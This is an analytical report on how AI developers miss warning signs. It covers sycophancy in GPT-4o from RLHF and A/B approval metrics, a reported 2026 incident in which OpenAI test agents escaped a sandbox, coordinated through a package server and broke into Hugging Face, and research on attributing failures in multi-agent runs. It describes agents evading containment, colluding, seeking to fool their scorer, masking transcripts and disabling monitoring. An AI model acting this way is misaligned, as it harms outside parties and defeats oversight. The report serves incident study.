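Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this kind of drift happens (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They find that its direction depends, to a first approximation, on one gap: the average reward for answers that endorse the user's belief, minus the average reward for answers that do not. In symbols,

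$$\Delta p \approx \beta \, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{endorse}} - \bar r_{\text{other}})$$

where p is the share of answers that endorse the belief, Δp is the change in that share, and β is the strength of the training. If the gap is positive, the model agrees with users more often after training.

When engineers add reward signals together, the score gaps between types of answer also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores endorsing answers 0.20 lower than other answers, the thumbs signal scores them 0.15 higher, and a second change adds another 0.10.

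| Signals in use | Total gap | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal alone | −0.20 | Less agreement |
| Main signal and thumbs | −0.05 | Less agreement |
| Main signal and second change | −0.10 | Less agreement |
| All three | +0.05 | More agreement |

Engineers who tested each change separately would find that training still made the model less sycophantic. Training makes the model more sycophantic only when the changes are combined. But if the engineers measured how much the model agreed with users, they would see that each change weakened the restraint on sycophancy before they combined the changes.

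OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes the most direct test, retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

Lambert reports that many respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He disagrees, saying that the people who train model behaviour are not thinking about user retention at all. That is hard to reconcile with the Times investigation, which found that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025. But rewarding approval could make a model flattering even if nobody at OpenAI wanted that.

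### A test that shared the bias of the training

OpenAI used user approval as one of the signals for both training and evaluating the model. A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose users state a belief with every question and are right 70% of the time. The old and new versions of the model both confirm every correct belief, but the old version corrects two-thirds of the mistaken users and the new version only one-third. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of those that correct them.

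| Per 100 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs confirmed | 70 | 70 |
| Mistaken beliefs corrected | 20 | 10 |
| Mistaken beliefs confirmed | 10 | 20 |
| **Accurate answers** | **90** | **80** |
| **Thumbs-up** | **74** | **77** |

Accuracy falls by ten points while approval rises by three. A larger test would not help, because by the formula used earlier for Claude, about 3,350 ratings for each version would probably give the company a statistically significant result in favour of the worse model.

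Under Bayes' rule, the A/B result was ambiguous because either a better model or a more flattering one could have won. Adding thumbs ratings to the training made the result more ambiguous. Once engineers train a model to earn approval, higher approval mainly shows that the training worked, much as the lamp at Three Mile Island showed only that the power was off.

Having people rate answers to prompts they did not write might reduce sycophancy. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A rater who does not share the prompt writer's belief has less reason to enjoy seeing it confirmed. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions may bias even independent raters in the same direction, and that checking whether raters agree will not remove this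 bias.

Ratings of Claude suggest that users can also approve of answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations in which the model risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. Where the distortion had actually happened, approval was well below average if it affected users' actions or value judgements, but above average if it affected their view of reality. A plausible explanation is that people can regret an action, but someone who still believes a falsehood doesn't know they were misled.

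### From launch to rollback

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had to weigh these impressions against the update's good scores, and it chose to launch.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete; chief executive Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
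| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI recognises the problem; late that night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, and teams meet to look for the cause |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes after about 24 hours |

The new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but the rollback required replacing the model itself. OpenAI says this took about a day because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

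Users started complaining as soon as they had the update, even though the A/B testers had liked it. One likely reason is that people posted their conversations online. A user may be pleased to hear that their idea is brilliant until they see the chatbot say the same to everyone and realize that the praise means nothing. But the people who complained were not a representative sample, and most users may have noticed little.

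The rollback restored a version that still had the fault, an update from late March known internally as GG. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG had improved at maths, science and coding. If GG was already too flattering, the April changes cannot be the only cause of the fault.

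A sign of this had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails appeared to be compliments. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The Times does not attribute these cases to HH, which was in general use for only a few days.

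### When should a tester's unease stop a launch?

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that models often seem odd and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. He also quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. That is too strong as a general rule, because people remember the hunches that came true. This case became famous because the testers were right, and developers don't publish lists of updates that felt wrong but turned out to be fine.

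Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 20 has a serious fault that the metrics cannot detect, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of these updates and 15% of the sound ones. Because testers are four times as likely to feel uneasy about a faulty update, their unease raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 17%. Roughly five alarms in six would be false. A delay could still be worthwhile if it gave engineers time to find the fault and if a faulty launch would do more than about five times as much damage as delaying a sound update.

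The good metrics were evidence against the testers' concerns only if they would have looked worse had the testers been right. None of OpenAI's offline evaluations tracked sycophancy before launch, and flattery could have left the A/B results unchanged or improved them. Even a hundred more good scores in coding and maths would not have shown whether the model flattered people.

Developers can also turn a vague impression into a test, and the testers' complaint may not have been very vague. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations, and that it set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy outside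 the formal review.

Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Another published test asks a model to assess the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics with and without a user comment such as "I really like…". The comment should make no difference to the assessment, and the test doesn't rely on users' ratings of the feedback. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran it on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. Excluding ties, the model's feedback was more positive with the comment 94.7% of the time, and 65.2% of the time when its instructions put accuracy first.

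### Do users prefer flattering answers?

In most experiments people prefer flattery, but the result depends on what researchers compare it with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

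Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. They also felt 25 to 62% more in the right and were 10 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects are clear, but the experiments had no neutral condition, so they show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong. OpenAI's users had a slightly different choice.

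In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

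Two studies asked whether extra flattery makes an ordinary chatbot more popular. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one version each. They measured accuracy separately, by having a simulated user repeatedly push the model towards wrong answers:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
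| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Participants rated the most accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version with no special instructions. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its agreement, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its honesty.

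Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one. They had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing or sharing money, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could easily be chance. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for users' first inclinations than against them, yet on average it moved people away from those inclinations and improved their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

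The results are consistent with each other if people dislike a chatbot that opposes them but gain little from more flattery than they already get from today's models. Conlon and Schwardmann's study is the most similar to OpenAI's A/B test, because participants compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one without knowing which was which. The flattering one did slightly worse. HH may therefore have won because of its other improvements, with users barely noticing the flattery, which complicates the usual account of GPT-4o. The study's tasks were mostly impersonal, though, and chatbot replies were only about two sentences long, so flattery may matter more when people talk about themselves.

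### What OpenAI has measured since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. For some updates, it planned an optional early testing phase.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical report on the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the main advances. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B result is more reassuring because OpenAI was now using such a test to measure the flattery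 itself as well as users' reactions to it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Before releasing some later models, including the one in its *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI also estimated how often their answers to realistic user traffic would contain forbidden content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* says that, in earlier research, this approach could predict whether violations would increase sharply. A similar forecast for flattery would need a reliable way to recognise flattery. OpenAI uses AI models to grade many of its tests, and a grader trained on human preferences might be too tolerant of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also used a model to rate sycophancy, and found that its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

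Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

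## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: warnings missed by the operators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents as the likely intruders until 20 July. OpenAI had no measurement of the fault in GPT-4o, but in this case its staff had received several warnings, the earliest more than six weeks before the attack.

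Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI staff's side of the incident comes from a technical report that the company published on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report by saying that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

### The test environment

The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. It also switched off the safeguards used in its commercial models so that it could measure everything the models could do. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They used it as an improvised message board and a route to the internet.

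Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's developers had suggested that some tasks had no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The scores could not have revealed this pattern, because an agent that gives up on an impossible task gets the same zero as one that keeps looking for a way out of the sandbox.

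### The warnings in order

| Date (2026) | Signal | Who received it | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI does not say | OpenAI mentions no action |
| 27 June | A security alert about scanning inside the research environment | On-call responders | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
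| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy agent activity, and an alert followed | Incident responders | Someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Rebuilt the service, revoked credentials, closed the known routes; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | OpenAI's data might be affected | Asked Hugging Face about it on 17 July |
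| 19 July | A security alert about unusual requests linked to Artifactory | Security responders | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Security responders | The agents were probably the intruders at Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation; OpenAI went public on 21 July |

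The entry for 27 June is the most troubling because OpenAI's responders had essentially the right explanation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had the wrong one. The responders knew that agents were communicating through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems. OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. Stopping it would have caused some delay, but OpenAI could have restarted it later.

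OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet the on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use in May.

In July the responders treated the failure as a break-in through a software flaw, which was correct but incomplete. They found the flaw, blocked it and reported it to Artifactory's developer. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so a check that day would have suggested the repair had worked. But the repair did not change the agents or the impossible tasks. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

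In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and only afterwards as a result of misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways nobody intended. Treating the problem as a security issue would also explain the repair of early July, because a security team that finds an open route closes it. However, a persistent agent with an unsolvable task will look for another route.

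### How two companies discovered they had the same incident

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. This account comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

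The match alone did not prove that the agents were the intruders, because they had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the storage account the agents were using, and an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to leave either trace.

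Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of a talk by co-founder Thomas Wolf, the company's security team noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and quickly concluded that no ordinary human attacker worked like this. But it could not tell whose agents they were. Wolf added that safety restrictions kept the team from using commercial language models to analyse the attack, so it switched to an open model. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but could not see Hugging Face's servers.

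The two companies were already in contact on 17 July (16 July in Willison's timeline), but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and it does not say whether anyone compared technical details. A comparison on 17 July would have come four days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It would have helped OpenAI more, because the agents were gaining control of further parts of its research infrastructure on 19 July. That activity set off the alert that day, although the attack on Hugging Face had not set off any alert at OpenAI.

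The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from state attorneys general, describes the discovery less favourably. It says that OpenAI identified its own products as the source only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. This is true of the break-in, but the letter leaves out that OpenAI had found the trouble in its own network first, and that it was OpenAI that made contact on 20 July.

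### Why the signals were hard to read

Activity that resembles an attack is normal in a test of hacking ability. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one of every 50 security evaluations, and a network-scanning alarm goes off in every run with an escape and in 80% of the runs without one. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so the alarm raises the probability of an escape from 2% to about 2.5%. An engineer who sees many of these alarms will learn to ignore them.

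An alarm that went off only when agents scanned machines outside their assigned tasks would be much more informative. If it went off in 1% of contained runs, an alarm would raise the probability of an escape to 67%. So the ambiguity came partly from the choice of what to measure. The ambiguity also does little to excuse what happened on 27 June, because by the end of that day the responders had investigated and were no longer relying on the alarm alone.

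Part of the fault also arose in training, where the May activity took place, while the attack grew out of an evaluation in July. The experimental model that did most of the damage had started training on 11 June, according to Willison, while earlier agents' messages and the route to the internet were still available through Artifactory. Training rewarded the model for some of its successful shortcuts. Leaving the May warning unresolved kept that route open and probably also helped teach this model to use it.

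When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply. A simple count would have missed this change. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article drawing on Fortune, describes a wider form of this problem. Developers run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to watch them, so they can see scores rise without seeing clearly what behaviour produces them.

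The number of agents made matters worse. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the events for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly working alone. About 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

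The group's plans were spread over many traces. Some agents took risks that ruined their own chances of passing because the result might help the others. Such an agent's run could look like a crash or an ordinary failure in its trace, and certainly in its score. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the reviewers picked at random, nine had at some point received work from it, sometimes through intermediaries. A person reading those nine traces separately would have had trouble seeing that they belonged to one project.

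However, a single trace was often enough to show that something was wrong, because agents who found the board wrote about it excitedly in their reasoning. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the smallest number that could be called tens of thousands, the 1,200 would be 6% of them. Anyone who read 50 random transcripts after the attack would then have had about a 95% chance of finding a participant. Prevention would have been harder, because only about 50 agents had joined a few hours after the first message. On the same assumption, a reader would have needed almost 1,200 transcripts for the same chance, which is too many for a person on call but not for an automatic monitor.

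OpenAI had no such monitor watching these runs. In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes from OpenAI's account that the company's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

### What the records reveal about motives

The investigators disagree about what the agents were after. OpenAI says they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face also concluded that the intruders wanted the answers to a security test, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. On this account, they entered Hugging Face mainly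 to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The difference matters for preventing a repetition, because guarding the answers more closely would do little about agents that already have them. Financiarul's article mentions one incentive that fits either account. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the test's scoring and found that an agent got the same failing result whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. An agent that could not solve its task therefore had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

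Wijk and colleagues have better evidence than the confessions that users extracted from Claude afterwards, because they read what the agents wrote before and during their actions. But a model's written reasoning is still an indirect signal of what drives its behaviour, and these agents were trying to make their transcripts look innocent to the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers checked contained small inaccuracies about what the agent had done. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither account settles whether they do.

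The review was also narrow. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier training incidents or how OpenAI's staff had responded. They had to reconstruct the timestamps, and the automatic classification they used to sort the messages was unreliable for some categories. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but the reviewers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, where the review also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

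Running the same models again with one thing changed would test their motive better than collecting more transcripts, which might not settle it. For instance, investigators could tell the models exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still go looking for it. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

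### Missing signals and signals nobody connected

Operators can miss a fault because no signal reaches them, as at Three Mile Island, where no instrument measured the water over the core. They can also miss one because the signals reach different people or arrive in different weeks, and nobody puts them together.

From late May to 5 July, people at OpenAI received the signals but did not connect them. OpenAI lists no alert of its own from 8 to 13 July, when the agents returned to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The agents' transcripts contained the evidence, but no person or program checked them for it in time. OpenAI says its newer monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it designed that monitoring knowing what had happened.

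More alarms can help when a signal is missing, but they may do harm when nobody connects the signals already coming in, as they did at Three Mile Island. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders needed to know what a different team had seen in May, rather than get another alert. Someone with the authority to stop the evaluation also needed to know what the responders had found.

A case in Australia took longer to come to light. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to California's complaint against the company, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the sites was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where the access was discovered only in August and notification followed in September. By comparison, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion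 to its agents nine days after they first got in, with help from Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion and was investigating it. If anyone had noticed the Australian access in June, OpenAI would have had one more warning before the attack on Hugging Face, and a clear one, because its agents were already inside someone else's systems.

### Unforeseeable, or neglected?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. This is close to Perrow's idea of a normal accident. The agents also used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Even one of the three outside investigators published an essay on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

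Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, takes the opposite view. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks. The earlier letter from the attorneys general cites press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. OpenAI has itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It replied that the lawsuit singles it out, and in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson describes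 misaligned behaviour as a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The two sides are partly talking about different events. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get out of their sandbox through Artifactory in May, in June and again in early July, so another escape was a foreseeable risk when the evaluations resumed on 7 July. That risk was reason enough to stop the evaluation, even though hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack this particular company.

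Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its security staff handled in those weeks, or how many harmless evaluations they would have halted under a stricter rule. If there were hundreds, the advice of 27 June is easier to understand. But that excuse is stronger for alerts that nobody had time to investigate, and the responders had investigated this one. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

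Nothing published so far shows that any one person knew of all the warnings before 20 July, so "neglect" is not quite the right word if it suggests that somebody saw them all and ignored them. The case looks more like Hopkins's account of Three Mile Island, in which the Davis-Besse warning never reached the operators. OpenAI's failure is harder to excuse, because everyone involved worked for one company and the warnings had to pass only between colleagues.

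Findings published since October mostly weaken OpenAI's position, though they don't prove Bonta's. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lack of alerts could therefore mean either that the agents are behaving or that they have switched off the monitor. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and SGGP reports that it had made only 27 of these cases public. The total is the company's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. How far these incidents made the hack foreseeable depends on how many OpenAI knew about before July, and the published accounts of the complaint do not give that number.

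The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

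## Experiments in which the true cause is known

In the incidents so far, investigators worked out the cause only afterwards, and they never fully explained some of the complaints about Claude. Incidents also don't show how many faults operators misdiagnosed and then forgot. To measure how often a diagnosis is right, researchers need failures whose cause they already know, either because experts have labelled it or the researchers planted it.

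Researchers have mostly run two kinds of experiment. In failure attribution experiments, people or models try to identify the agent and step responsible for a failed run. In hint experiments, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a model that followed the hint mentions it in its written reasoning.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for testing failure attribution. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 groups of agents, some designed by hand and others assembled by an algorithm. Three annotators labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, discussing the cases they were unsure about, and their labels serve as the correct answers.

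The annotators looked for the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Let F be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds. If τ is the original run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : F(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } F(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

The annotators had only the records, so they had to imagine how each corrected run would have ended.

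Models did poorly at first. Zhang and colleagues' best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, and some of their methods did worse than random guessing. One method gave a model the whole trace at once. Another showed it one step at a time until it reported an error. A third had it choose which half of the trace contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on.

Searching for a fault by repeated halving works well on an assembly line but badly on a trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that halving identified the right step in 12.9% of failures, compared with 28.1% for reading the whole trace at once. A message halfway through a trace may look fine until someone compares it with an earlier instruction or a later result.

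### An error that surfaces in another agent's output

Suppose a school asks a group of agents what 40 laptops will cost, including 20% sales tax. The supplier's page lists each laptop at £500 before tax and £600 after tax.

| Step | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the price of a laptop and the calculator to add tax |
| 2 | Researcher | "£600 each" |
| 3 | Calculator | 40 × £600 × 1.2 = £28,800 |
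| 4 | Checker | Confirms the arithmetic |
| 5 | Writer | Tells the school that the laptops will cost £28,800 |

The right answer is £24,000. The error starts by step 2, when the researcher reports a price without mentioning that it includes tax, but the first wrong number appears in the calculator's output. Although the calculator multiplied correctly, someone who works backwards from the wrong total will suspect it.

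Several corrections would have prevented the failure. The planner could have requested the price before tax, the researcher could have specified which price it was reporting, and the checker could have opened the supplier's page.

Published rules for choosing the decisive step give different answers for this trace. The rule in Who&When selects step 1 if a clearer request would have brought back the right price, and step 2 otherwise. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses an error it was responsible for catching, because the group could still have recovered until then. If this checker's job included verifying facts, their rule selects step 4. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) selects the first action that makes the goal unreachable, which here would be the writer's answer at step 5.

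The most useful rule depends on what the developer wants to repair. Changing the planner's request would prevent this mistake about tax, while a better checker might catch many others too.

Chance complicates all of these rules. If a developer corrects step 2 and reruns the rest ten times, the agents might succeed in seven runs and make new mistakes in the other three. In that case, the original error made failure more likely but did not fully determine it. A developer who reran the trace only once could conclude either that the error caused the failure or that it didn't.

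### Experts who choose different steps

Many failures may have no single correct diagnosis, as In, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three experts to read 289 failed traces independently and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, while 27.8% were marked by two and 56.1% by just one.

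The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of this disagreement may reflect how strict each was about small mistakes. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one component and one step for each failure, and they agreed more often. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is fairly good agreement, but the experts still often started with different answers.

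People seem to agree more easily on what kind of mistake occurred. The MAST taxonomy sorts the failures of agent groups into 14 kinds, in three categories: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Its developers reached an agreement of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale, though they had repeatedly revised the categories to make agreement easier. The laptop trace would fit all three categories, since the request was vague, the researcher left out something the calculator needed, and the checker did not check the price. MAST classifies whole runs, so it does not identify the step a developer should change.

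Naagarajan and Streif replayed runs rather than relying on opinion. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and succeeds if it leaves the right entries in a database. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. A step made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up, often by transferring the customer to a human.

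All 596 of these runs came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released in 2024. Replay found a decisive step in 36.4% of its airline failures but in only 2.3% of its retail failures. For GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the benchmark, it found one in 63.3% of retail failures and 87.4% of telecom support failures. Because the share of failures with a decisive step varies so much by system and task, a developer should find out how common such steps are in their own system before using a tool to identify one.

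### A rule that reads nothing

When an agent gave up, Naagarajan and Streif by convention labelled the point where it did so as the decisive step. They then tried a rule that always names the last step of a run without reading any of it. On three of their test sets, the rule was right in 67% to 96% of failures and beat every other method they tested. But on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, it did little better than chance.

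They conclude that researchers should report how much better a method does than the best rule of this kind. Applied to Who&When, this comparison makes the early results look weak and some of the later ones look good:

| Accuracy in naming the exact step | Teams assembled by algorithm | Teams designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the first or last step, whichever does better | 16% | 12% |
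| Best result of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best published result cited by Naagarajan and Streif, 2026 | 52% | 28% |

In 2025, a developer debugging a hand-designed team of AI agents would have found the faulty step more often by always picking the last one than by using the diagnostic systems then available. The best later systems are more than twice as accurate as any such rule, but they still pick the wrong step nearly half the time, even on the easier half of the benchmark.

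Training a model specifically for attribution seems to help. In *AgenTracer*, a model trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, beat much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18% on Who&When. Its training data came from replaying runs with changes and from deliberately adding faults.

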